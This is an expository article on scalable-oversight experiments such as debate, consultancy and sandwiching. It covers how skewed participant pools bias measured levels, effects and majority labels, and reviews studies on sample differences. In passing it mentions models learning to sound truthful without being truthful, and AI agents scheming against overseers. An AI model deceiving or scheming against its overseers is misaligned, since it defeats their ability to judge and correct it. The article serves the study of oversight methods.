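# When an unrepresentative participant pool undermines an AI oversight experiment: checkable tasks and value judgments

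## Two roles a participant can play in an oversight experiment

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. It arises in both training and use. Developers commonly improve a chatbot by asking people to rate its answers, then rewarding the model for answers like those rated highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore examines whether a weak judge gives a stronger model better rewards after reading two opposing arguments than after reading one or none.

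Researchers usually test such methods on whoever they can recruit. All 19 participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues worked for New York University, and 12 of them were undergraduates on its debate team. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 192 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 97%. A study's participant pool is the people who take part in it. Its target population is the people whose judgment or performance researchers want to learn about, such as the staff who will one day supervise AI systems, or everyone who uses a chatbot. The two rarely match closely, and how much the mismatch matters depends on the role participants play in the experiment.

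### How a sandwiching experiment works

To check whether a supervisor reached the right answer, an experimenter needs a person or other source that already has it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a design known as sandwiching. It uses tasks on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, the experts. The less capable group tries to reproduce the experts' judgments with help from the model but not from the experts. In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get reliable medical advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. Clinicians would assess the advice only at the end.

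Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They replaced the experts with an answer key, which doesn't depend on what participants say. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU while chatting with an AI assistant, then answered a different hundred questions without it. Participants averaged 57% alone. The assistant alone scored 57% with a plain prompt and 66% with more elaborate prompting. Participants using the assistant scored 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts.

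Bowman and colleagues hired ten people, five for the exam questions and five for a reading task, but used data from only eight. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and also outscored the model. The sandwiching design needs participants who are less capable than the model at the task, so excluding these two was reasonable, though the researchers acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant didn't help. Participants in this kind of experiment should compare to the model roughly as future supervisors will compare to theirs, but they need not be representative of the public.

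The protocol is the procedure that helps participants evaluate the AI, and the simplest one is free conversation. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the participant, acting as judge, decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side tends to win. In consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced, one adviser argues for one answer, and the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues instead showed participants the model's actual answer, and in one of their studies they chose questions on which the model was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always deferred to it would score 75%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score deference alone would produce.

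### The judge as a measuring instrument

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two debaters have read a science-fiction story that the judge never sees. The stories average 27,700 characters. The judge gets a question about the story with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each debater defends one. Each debater may quote up to 250 characters of the story per round, so a round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round, the judge states how probable each answer is and either ends the debate or asks for another round. General knowledge is almost no help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

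The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who ends at 80% on the right answer after two extensions scores about −0.42. A judge who ends at 80% on the wrong answer, leaving 20% for the right one, scores about −2.42. Nobody can work out p without knowing which answer is correct, and here the story settles that. So Michael and colleagues could count mistakes, and they found judges right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

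In a checkable task, the judge serves as a measuring instrument. The correct answer does not depend on the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. Some judges are less accurate than others, and a pool of practised debaters may well catch evasions that hurried survey-takers would miss.

Participants' prior knowledge matters too. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the MMLU experiment, they found that assisted participants were less likely to be right on questions where the conversation had gone beyond one turn. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer, which would raise the joint score without any skill at catching the model's errors. People may also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern is only suggestive. But if they are right, a pool with different knowledge would have shown a different benefit from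 the assistant, even though the correct answers to the exam questions would have been the same.

### The rater as the source of the answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for jokes about a religion, the chatbot supplies a few mild ones, and an experimenter asks participants whether the reply is harmful. One participant sees contempt passed off as humour, while another sees harmless teasing, though both have understood the reply and know the same facts. The scoring formula can't be applied, because no story or record shows which verdict is correct. In a value-laden task like this one, the participants are the source of the answer, because the verdict "harmful" consists of their judgments, combined in some way. A more devout pool might return a different verdict, and the experimenter would have no answer key to show that either pool was mistaken.

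Raters can still misread items or click at random to finish sooner. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a study of people labelling misogynistic tweets, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) separate disagreement caused by unclear items or instructions from disagreement inherent in the topic, where two workers hold different opinions. Better instructions can clear up confusion but not a difference of opinion. The usual quality check compares each worker's labels with a gold standard. Hettiachchi and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied this check on objective tasks, where departing from the standard counts as an error. The same check could remove people from a harm-rating task for holding a minority view.

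An experimenter cannot mark harm ratings against a right answer, even if one exists. It might be the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, consider this idea, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, as a definition of what an AI system should aim at. They expect disagreement about good and bad actions to persist between individuals and between cultures even under those conditions, in which case an ideally informed rater is still a source. Even if they are wrong, the experimenter has no access to the ideal answer.

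The same split appears in the formal theory. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a person who checks a language model's claim piece by piece and sometimes gets a check wrong. Their analysis covers only statements that are definitely true or false. They contrast it with mathematical analyses of debate in which an algorithm does the checking, occasionally consulting a human whose judgments define what is correct. A proof of the second kind can guarantee that the result follows from that human's judgments, but not that another human would have judged the same way.

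### Where answer keys come from

Most tasks fall somewhere between the story and the joke. Irving and Askell note that human judgments of "better" and "worse" mix facts with values and that the two can't be cleanly separated. A task's place on the range depends on where its key comes from. The origins below are ordered by how much say the key's makers have over its content, from almost none to all of it.

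Formal proofs and program tests are at one end. A computer checks the proof or runs the program, and the result does not depend on who starts it. People still choose how to state the problem, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim behind it.

A hidden text provides an answer key that is nearly as reliable, though people have to write the questions and mark the correct answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about stories. They kept only questions for which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the marked answer and rated the question unambiguous. This filter makes the key more reliable partly by discarding questions that readers interpret differently. Such questions are not rare in reading tests, and participants in the study by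 Bowman and colleagues complained that their assistant was worst at questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was.

An experimenter can score forecasts against later events, once the wording of each question is fixed. Irving and Askell cite a forecasting project in which some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Nobody could have established that without events to score the forecasts against. The drawback is that the experimenter has to assemble enough good questions and wait for the outcomes.

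When experts verify the answers, the answer key starts to depend on whom the experimenter asks, though only slightly if the experts agree. Irving and Askell suggest debates on questions to which a field has an agreed answer, which they consider only approximately true but good enough for an informative experiment. Where experts disagree, the choice of expert determines the answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to deciding whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working against its overseers. Experts can weigh the same evidence differently, but current protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each such sub-question.

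The labels in the tweet study are "expert" only in a broad sense. Two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets, and a third, a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law, resolved conflicting labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues measured workers against these labels, but state that the labels are not equivalent to ground truth because hate speech is hard to define.

A written policy replaces the question "is this harmful?" with "does this break the rule?" The second question may well be checkable, but the answer key then depends on what the rule's writers chose to forbid.

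A majority vote serves a different purpose in each of the two roles. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than the individual judges if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is wrong more than half the time. For example, the majority of three independent judges is right 78% of the time if each has a 70% chance of being right, but only 35% of the time if each has a 40% chance. When Bowman and colleagues combined their assisted participants' exam answers, weighting each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 75% to 78%. They could measure that gain because the exam had a separate answer key. When participants rate harm, their majority vote is itself the answer key, and different participants might have produced a different one.

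Sometimes a vote measures what a community thinks is right. Irving and Askell describe a trust game in which one player hands money to a second, who decides how much to return. In one community the right thing to do may be to return at least half, while in another it may be different. A researcher can find out by asking people in the community what the second player should do. This question has a definite answer for each community, but only a participant pool that resembles the community can supply it.

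Mixed tasks occupy two places on the range, and in them the same participant is partly an instrument and partly a source. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assess claims about COVID-19 that have a factual answer key, but the effect of debate varies with the judges' prior beliefs. Irving and Askell note that in hiring, we may not know whether a particular applicant deserves the job, but most people would agree that the applicant's name should make no difference. An experimenter can score only whether the name affected the decision.

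### Common kinds of skew

Participant pools differ from target populations in familiar ways, including education, language, country, age, politics and experience with online studies. The 83 Prolific participants in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) were younger and more educated than the United States population in census data. The Prolific sample in *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of inputs built to fool AI models, also leaned young and included few Asian citizens and few speakers of languages used mainly in Asia. Large samples can be skewed too. The 7,434 people who rated AI replies on political issues for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) were mostly women and skewed young, and the researchers recruited slightly more conservatives because their pilot samples had leaned liberal. Differences in experience are easier to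 overlook. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 2,500 survey participants with Prolific's active workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Most demographic differences were modest, but in all three countries the survey had too few people with under 100 approved submissions. Because the comparison was with Prolific's own workers, it doesn't measure how they differ from everyone else.

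## How an unrepresentative pool changes a result

Whether an unrepresentative pool distorts a finding depends on what the researcher wants to learn. An oversight experiment can measure a level, such as the share of judges who pick the right answer, or an effect, such as how much that share rises when judges read a debate first. It can also produce a label, such as "harmful" for a chatbot's reply that most raters consider harmful. The same participants can give an inaccurate level but an accurate effect, and a modest error in the share of raters who consider a reply harmful can reverse its label.

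### Levels and effects

Suppose researchers want to know how well a country's adults judge AI answers. Graduates are 40% of those adults but 80% of the sample. Without help, graduates pick the right answer 70% of the time and everyone else 55% of the time. Debate raises these figures to 80% and 65%.

With debate, the sample's accuracy is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 77%. The target population's accuracy would be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 65 = 71%. The sample's accuracy is six points too high because the higher-scoring group is overrepresented.

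The same calculation works for any number of groups. Let s_g be group g's share of the sample, t_g its share of the target population and m_g its average score. The sample's average is the sum of s_g · m_g over all the groups, and the target's is the sum of t_g · m_g. Subtracting the second from the first gives

bias in the level = Σ (s_g − t_g) · m_g

where Σ means "add up over the groups". In the example, this is 0.4 × 80 − 0.4 × 65 = 6 points.

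For the protocol effect, replace each group's average with e_g, the number of points by which debate changes that group's accuracy:

bias in the effect = Σ (s_g − t_g) · e_g

Here both groups gain 10 points, so the bias is 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 0. The bias is zero whenever all groups gain the same amount. The shares add up to 1 in both the sample and the target, so the differences between them add up to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by the same gain. The level can still be biased, because graduates and others start at different levels.

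The sample's figure without debate is also six points too high (67% instead of 61%), so subtracting that figure from the one with debate removes the error. This works only if both figures come from the same pool. A researcher who compared the sample's 77% with a 61% baseline from a representative survey would conclude that debate added 16 points instead of 10.

A sample that gives the correct effect can still lead to a wrong decision if the decision depends on the level of accuracy. A developer who will use debate only where judges are right at least 75% of the time would use it based on the sample's 77%, even though the true figure is 71%.

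Both formulas assume that graduates in the sample perform like graduates in the target population, and that the same is true of non-graduates. But people without degrees who answer online surveys may perform differently from other people without degrees. If they do, the formulas need finer groups.

### When debate helps some groups more than others

If debate raises graduates' scores by 10 points, as before, but non-graduates' scores by only 2, the sample shows a gain of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, while the target population would gain 5.2. If debate confuses non-graduates and lowers their scores by 8 points, the sample still shows a gain of 6.4 points, though the true effect in the target population is a loss of 0.8.

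| Quantity | Graduates | Others | Sample | Target | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without debate | 70% | 55% | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| Accuracy with debate | 80% | 65% | 77% | 71% | +6 |
| Effect if others gain 10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Effect if others gain 2 | +10 | +2 | +8.4 | +5.2 | +3.2 |
| Effect if others lose 8 | +10 | −8 | +6.4 | −0.8 | +7.2 |

With two groups, the bias is the gap in graduates' share (0.4) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' effects. A badly skewed pool therefore causes little bias if the groups' effects are similar, and a pool with the right mix causes none, however much the effects differ. Both gaps must be substantial to reverse the sign of the result. In the example, debate harms the target population on average once non-graduates lose more than about 6.7 points, but the sample would not show harm until they lost more than 40.

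Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, made the same point with a simulation of political persuasion. They created three samples of 200 people: students, most of whom had no settled view; political activists, most of whom had a fixed one; and a random sample that fell in between. When a message moved everyone by 4 points, the estimates from all three samples were correct on average. They then had the message move people by 5 − 5Z points, where Z runs from 0 for someone with no settled view to 1 for someone with a fixed one. The average effect was now 4.5 points among students, 2.5 in the random sample and 0.5 among activists.

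A moderator is a trait with which an effect varies, like Z here or education in the debate example. When Druckman and Kam estimated how the effect changed with Z, instead of estimating a single average, all three samples gave the right answer again. This worked even though the student sample had only 20 people whose views were fixed, but such a small group can make the estimate imprecise. Similarly, if researchers report debate's effect separately for graduates and others, readers can work out the effect for any mix of the two. Post-stratification, which reweights the groups in a sample to match the target, relies on the same idea. The separate figures can also be more useful than a correct average. A developer who learned only that the public does 0.8 points worse with debate might abandon it, but one who learned that graduates gain 10 points and others lose 8 could hire graduates.

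Reweighting cannot help with a group that the sample lacks. If every judge were a graduate, the measured effect would be 10 points regardless of how debate affected non-graduates. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) explains that results from such a sample can look robust because effects vary little within it, but that this robustness applies only to populations of similar people. The participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues all worked for one university, so we can't learn from it how debate would work for people unlike them.

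### How a majority label can flip

With the same shares, a researcher might instead ask participants whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. If 40% of graduates and 65% of others would call it harmful, then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 65 = 45% of the sample would do so, compared with 55% of the target population. A researcher who labels replies by majority vote would record this one as harmless, though most of the target population would call it harmful.

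This can happen even if every participant reads carefully and answers honestly. Recruiting more people in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the sample's figure would still converge on 45%.

The 10-point bias flips the label only because opinion is close to evenly split. If 85% of the target population called the reply harmful, a sample that showed 75% would give the same label. A skewed pool is therefore most likely to change labels on contested items. In the accuracy example, a majority vote would pick the right answer in either pool, since 77% and 71% are both well above half.

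An unrepresentative sample can still give the right effect in value-laden tasks too. Suppose the developer softens the reply's wording, and the share who find it harmful falls by 10 points among both graduates and others. It falls from 45% to 35% in the sample and from 55% to 45% in the target population. The sample gives the right effect, but its majority label is "harmless" both before and after the change, while the target population's majority label goes from "harmful" to "harmless". Druckman and Kam make this distinction between causal and descriptive inference. A student sample may be adequate for finding out whether a news story makes people more supportive of a welfare programme, but quite unsuitable for finding out how many people support it.

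*Testing a policy intervention in the lab*, which compares students and non-students deciding whether to switch bank accounts, cites findings that fit this pattern. In earlier studies, data from standard participant pools differed significantly from data on the broader population, but the treatment in an experiment on distributive justice had a similar effect on students and non-students.

### What survey experiments have found

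Political scientists have done more than AI researchers to measure how often effects are similar across groups. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) reanalysed 27 survey experiments that researchers had run twice with the same protocol. One run used a nationally representative American sample, and the other used people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most of the experiments tested whether a text or image changed people's social or political attitudes. Earlier work had found similar average effects in the two kinds of sample, and Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why.

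The bias formula allows two explanations. The groups' effects may be nearly equal, in which case no mix of participants can distort the average. Or the effects may differ in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk, so the positive and negative terms in the sum happen to cancel. The first explanation is more reassuring because it would also hold for other skewed pools.

Coppock and colleagues divided participants into 16 groups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. They first checked whether each group responded similarly in both versions of an experiment, for example whether the effect on graduates was the same on MTurk as in the national sample. The two estimates of the effect differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some of the 59 are probably real. But the two estimates were never significant in opposite directions.

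They then compared groups within each experiment. Most of the groups' effects lay close to the overall average, and groups that seemed especially responsive in one version usually weren't in the other. Coppock and colleagues concluded in favor of the first explanation, that effects were nearly equal across groups. They cautioned that the groups were small, so the experiments could have missed moderate differences, and that the categories were crude, with everyone classed as either white or nonwhite. All the participants also lived in the United States.

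*Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* corrects the original article's count of 101,745 survey responses. That figure includes everyone in each survey wave, and counts some waves several times because they carried several experiments. The analyses used 69,599 observations, and none of the estimates changed.

A more serious worry is that the two kinds of sample could agree because both miss the same people. *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* notes that even representative surveys over-represent people who are eager to answer surveys, and that online convenience samples over-represent them more. But it found broadly similar effects among eager and reluctant participants.

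Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, found that supporters of both American parties changed their views in the direction of new information by roughly similar amounts, even though people might be expected to resist arguments against their own side. Across 20 earlier experiments, Coppock (2016) found no group, by demographics or prior attitudes, that moved away from the information. If that pattern held for debate, the case in which one group loses 8 points would be rare.

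In recent experiments with AI persuaders, differences between participants mostly had no detectable effect on how much they were persuaded. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether claims that a language model is politically biased make it less persuasive about economic misconceptions. The effect was somewhat larger among people close to the Democrats than among people close to the Republicans, but chance could easily have produced that difference, and people's trust in AI made no detectable difference. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers named in advance five traits that might make people more or less receptive to a model's arguments. None had a significant effect in a new sample of 1,523 people once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. The researchers had also predicted that people would move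 about equally whether the model argued for or against their own party's position, but the results did not support that.

Some effects depend on who takes part. *Online panels in social science research* reports that Americans become more opposed to abortion when a researcher first asks them to consider God's views on it, but that the finding does not replicate on MTurk, where most participants are atheists. In terms of the second formula, religious belief is the moderator, and the pool has far too few believers. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) cites growing evidence from a wider range of experiments that effects often vary substantially across subpopulations and settings. But a researcher who checks enough groups will find one that seems to respond differently, and *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025), a review with examples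 from education research, warns that many reported differences between groups have turned out to be false or exaggerated.

### The dispute over differences between panels

Age, education and party may be the wrong traits to look at. In *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) ran the same classic psychology experiments on 6,438 people, drawn from ten online panels and a group of university students. The default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected, was more than twice as large on MTurk as on Prolific (0.76 against 0.29 on a standard scale). The framing effect, the influence of wording on a choice between two policies, was only a third as large on MTurk as on Prolific (0.31 against 0.96).

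Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues traced part of this to differences in participants' reasoning ability, accumulated knowledge, attentiveness, and experience with the particular experiment. Attentive participants showed smaller default effects and larger framing effects, and experienced participants showed the reverse. MTurk's participants were less attentive and much more experienced than Prolific's, which would produce the opposite patterns in the two panels. In one of the follow-up studies, the four traits explained 30% more of the variation in responses, compared with 8% for age, gender and education. An oversight researcher could therefore match the public's age and education exactly and still recruit a pool that differs from the public in traits that affect the result.

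Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, found less reason to worry about differences between populations. They collected 70 sets of results in which different laboratories had run the same experiment on different populations. For each set they estimated H, the factor by which a single study's standard error (the usual measure of its uncertainty) should grow to allow for those differences. An H of 1 means no differences. The median was 1.08, and only four of the 70 exceeded 2. The median H was much higher when the experiment's design varied (3.36) and when different analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data (4.08). These last two medians come from only 11 and 5 estimates, nearly all in psychology. If they hold for oversight research, how a debate is run could affect its measured benefit more than who judges it.

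Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson disputed the comparison in a 2025 letter, *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*. As its title implies, similar populations will not reveal how much effects vary. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) conceded in their reply that most of their samples came from similar, mainly Western countries. But they reanalysed the 11 panels and found that the differences shrank after they removed anyone who had failed either of two attention checks. For framing, H fell from 3.0 to 1.6.

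That is a large reduction, but four of the five experiments still showed significant differences between panels. The filter also removed more than a third of the participants. Whether filtering improves the estimate depends on the target population. Trained staff who supervise an AI system might well pass such checks, so the filtered figure is more relevant for them. But dropping inattentive participants would make the sample less like members of the public who skim a chatbot's answer.

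### Why accuracy may behave differently

Most of the survey experiments measured whether a message moved people towards its conclusion, while an oversight experiment measures whether people reach the right answer, often after hearing both sides. Two groups that are equally persuadable can therefore still differ greatly in how much the arguments improve their answers.

Suppose that reading the argument for the right answer raises graduates' accuracy by 14 points and reading the opposing argument lowers it by 4, while for non-graduates the same arguments raise accuracy by 10 points and lower it by 8. A persuasion study that averaged the size of the two effects would show 9 points for both groups, and so no difference between them. But if the effects add up in a debate, graduates gain 10 points and non-graduates gain 2. The benefit of debate depends on the gap between a judge's response to sound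 arguments and to unsound ones, which the persuasion experiments weren't designed to measure.

Telling the two kinds of argument apart takes ability and attention, and a judge who hasn't taken in a debate can hardly benefit from it. Druckman and Kam argue that critics of student samples must say which trait would change the effect and why. When the outcome is accuracy, ability and attention are obvious candidates. In the last study by Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, participants with more knowledge, stronger reasoning or closer attention were better at identifying which version of each experiment they had just seen.

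Direct evidence on ability is limited and mixed. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* found that people who reason better about unfamiliar problems changed their attitudes more after a correction of misinformation, but the association was weak. In the first of two experiments, reasoning ability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitude change. Ability may have mattered more in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, which studied how people's performance declines during a long, monotonous task. Regular feedback helped in one experiment but not in another, whose participants scored much higher on reasoning tests. The two samples may also have differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that able people have less to gain from some kinds of help.

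Strong judges might have less to gain partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Judges who are right 95% of the time without debate can improve by at most 5 points. Likewise, the assistant had little to offer the two participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded because they outscored it. Weak judges can also fail to benefit, because someone who can't follow either argument will keep guessing and, with two options, will be right about half the time. Judges in the middle may then gain the most, so a pool of either experts or novices could make a useful protocol look worthless.

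The ceiling also means that a protocol can multiply every judge's odds of being right by the same factor but raise their accuracy by different amounts. When debate takes graduates from 70% to 80%, it multiplies their odds by about 1.7, from 7:3 to 4:1. The same factor would take the others from 55% to about 68%, a gain of 13 points, and judges who start at 95% to about 97%, a gain of 2. So even if the factor were the same for every judge, a pool with the wrong mix of ability would give the wrong effect in percentage points.

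## Reading and question answering with an answer key

People from different backgrounds can score differently even when every question has a fixed answer. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, measured these differences with POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses from 1,484 people recruited on Prolific to match the United States population in sex, age and race. Only one of the four tasks had an answer key, and in it 459 participants answered reading-comprehension questions. Other participants rated how offensive online comments were or how polite emails were, and their ratings varied with their backgrounds. The rest rewrote emails to make them more polite.

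### Which readers scored higher

Each of the 459 readers received about ten short passages, each with a question, and answered by highlighting words in the passage. Pei and Jurgens took the 1,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading test for language models. For 305 of the questions, the passage didn't contain the answer, and the reader had to notice this.

They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which compares the highlighted words with the words in the answer key. Precision (P) is the share of the highlighted words that are in the key. Recall (R) is the share of the key's words that the reader highlighted. F1 combines the two:

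F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the key is "eleven years" and a reader highlights "eleven years after he left", recall is 1, because the reader included both words of the key. Precision is 2/5, because three of the five highlighted words are extra. F1 is then 0.57, even though the reader found the answer. In a sample of errors that Pei and Jurgens examined, participants had mostly found the right answer but highlighted too much. An F1 score therefore reflects how tightly people highlight as well as how well they read.

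They then used a regression to estimate how much scores differed between people who differed in one trait but shared the others. For each trait, they compared the other groups with a reference group. An Asian man aged 18–25 with a high-school education, who belongs to all the reference groups, would score 0.58 on average.

| Trait | Group | Reference group | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | College degree | High school | +0.027 (not significant) |
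| Education | Graduate degree | High school | +0.060 |
| Age | 50–54 | 18–25 | +0.116 |
| Age | Over 65 | 18–25 | +0.008 (not significant) |
| Race | White | Asian | −0.062 |
| Race | Black | Asian | −0.092 |
| Race | Hispanic | Asian | −0.149 |
| Gender | Women | Men | −0.031 |

"Graduate degree" here means a master's degree or doctorate. The figures for race are easy to misread because they are relative to Asian participants. Compared with white participants, Black participants scored 0.030 lower and Hispanic participants 0.087 lower.

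Pei and Jurgens connect the racial gaps to unequal schooling and economic opportunity in the United States, which earlier research has linked to reading ability. They suggest that people with graduate degrees are more likely to have jobs that involve a lot of reading, and they cite evidence that reading ability rises moderately with age. They acknowledge their survey can't test any of these causes. The explanation for age fits only part of the data, since participants over 60 scored about the same as those under 25.

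The regression has no measure of reading skill, effort or native language, so it can't show which of these produced the gaps. It also accounts for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences in reading ability between people, so its standard errors are probably too small. If the correlation between one person's scores on different questions were only 0.1, the true standard errors would be about 1.4 times as large. The gap between men and women would then no longer be significant, but the gaps for Hispanic participants and people with graduate degrees would still be.

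Even taken at face value, these differences bias the level only slightly. Suppose the share of participants with graduate degrees is 50 percentage points too high and the share who stopped at high school is 50 points too low. By the first formula in the previous section, average F1 would be too high by 0.5 × 0.060 = 0.03. If the extra participants replaced people with college degrees instead, the error would be less than 0.02. Errors from several traits can add up, so a pool that was also too old or had too few Hispanic participants could be further off.

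### When the key is wrong

Pei and Jurgens also checked the answer key on 50 questions where F1 was below 1 and found that at least one participant had answered each of them correctly. They report that the key was "only correct in 12" of the 50, that participants were right and the key wrong in 8, and that both were wrong in 2. These counts leave 28 questions unexplained.

Taken literally, the first count means that the key was wrong in 38 cases, but the other two counts account for only 10. Perhaps the key alone was right in 12 cases, and in the other 28 both answers were acceptable but worded differently. The key would then be wrong in 10 of the 50 disputed questions, which is still a fifth. The rate across the whole test would be lower because mistakes in the key tend to cause disputes.

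A faulty key makes differences between judges look smaller. Take questions with two possible answers, and let w be the share for which the key marks the wrong one. A judge whose true accuracy is a agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the key's, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w = w + a(1 − 2w)

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of questions, a judge who is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A protocol that raises accuracy by 10 points appears to raise it by 8. Gaps between groups of participants shrink in the same proportion, and the key's errors lower the best judges' scores the most.

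The formula fails if the answer key's mistakes reflect how its writers read the passages. Participants who read the passages the same way would gain marks for making the same mistakes, so the makeup of the pool would affect the score in a way that looks like a difference in ability.

Some questions may not have a single right answer. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) examined the arguments that freelance writers had produced for both answers to questions about stories. On most factual questions, one answer was clearly right. But on questions of general interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be right, and the one marked correct was only better or more complete. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate.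 Khan and colleagues removed ambiguous questions in advance, so this problem affects their results less, but those results apply only to questions on which careful readers agree.

### Keeping the best judges, or dropping them

Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people answer questions about a story they don't have time to read properly. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could look through the story and saw short quotations from it. In one condition, they also read an argument for each of the two answers, then a counter-argument to each.

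The researchers recruited judges through Upwork, a freelancing website, and asked applicants to write two short answers, one about what makes an argument convincing and one a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. They rated 56 of the 144 applicants as "strong hires", based on whether the writing was thoughtful, largely free of errors and backed by evidence. They took 32 of these, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who had been most accurate once they could consult the story the questions were about.

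These 16 judges were right 75% of the time without arguments, 73% with the first arguments, and 72% with the counter-arguments as well. Otherwise, they chose the wrong answer or declined to choose. When the researchers changed the bonuses to discourage uncertain answers, judges gave about 4.9 right answers for every wrong one by the second judgment, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was significant.

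The 16 judges represent perhaps the top ninth of people who apply for such work. The pilot selected people who could find an answer in a story quickly, and weaker readers might have gained more from the arguments or been more easily misled. Parrish and colleagues ran an earlier version with MTurk workers and a single round of arguments, and the arguments didn't help those workers either, so it is less likely that screening alone hid a benefit.

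Bowman and colleagues instead excluded high scorers. Their reading task also used long stories and a five-minute limit, but participants could talk to an AI assistant. The participant excluded from this task had scored 89% alone, while the other four averaged 49%. With the assistant, those four improved by about 36 points. The corresponding gain on the exam questions was 18 points. If the excluded participant in each group had gained nothing, the average gains for all five people would have been about 29 points on the reading task and 14 on the exam.

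Both choices were reasonable, but they can lead to different estimates of the same protocol's benefit. If a protocol raises accuracy by 9 points in the weakest and middle thirds of a population but doesn't help the strongest third, the average gain is 6 points. A researcher who kept only the stronger half would measure a gain of 3 points, while one who removed the strongest fifth would measure 7.5.

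Screening may not explain why one study found a large benefit and the other found none, because the studies also gave participants different kinds of help. Bowman and colleagues' participants could ask an assistant anything they liked. The judges in the other study read fixed pairs of arguments, and one argument in each pair was for the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues didn't hold a reading test, but their pool was skilled because most of the 19 participants were competitive debaters. Khan and colleagues' judges were 30 workers they had vetted for reasoning. These judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates between AI models, compared with 60% without help.

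In both studies, the judges couldn't read the story. Choosing good readers as judges tends to reduce the measured benefit of a protocol when they can consult the text, because they can find the answer alone. When the text is hidden, even the best reader has to rely on the debaters, so skill helps mainly with using the debate, such as noticing an evasion or a quotation that doesn't support the claim. Choosing skilled judges may then increase the measured benefit. We therefore can't assume that the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy among university debaters would be as large among other people.

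Results from a screened pool are useful to an AI developer that plans to hire overseers with a similar test, but only if it keeps using that test. If one applicant in nine passes, hiring a thousand overseers takes about nine thousand applicants. If the developer accepts weaker applicants to fill the posts, its overseers will be unlike the judges in the experiment.
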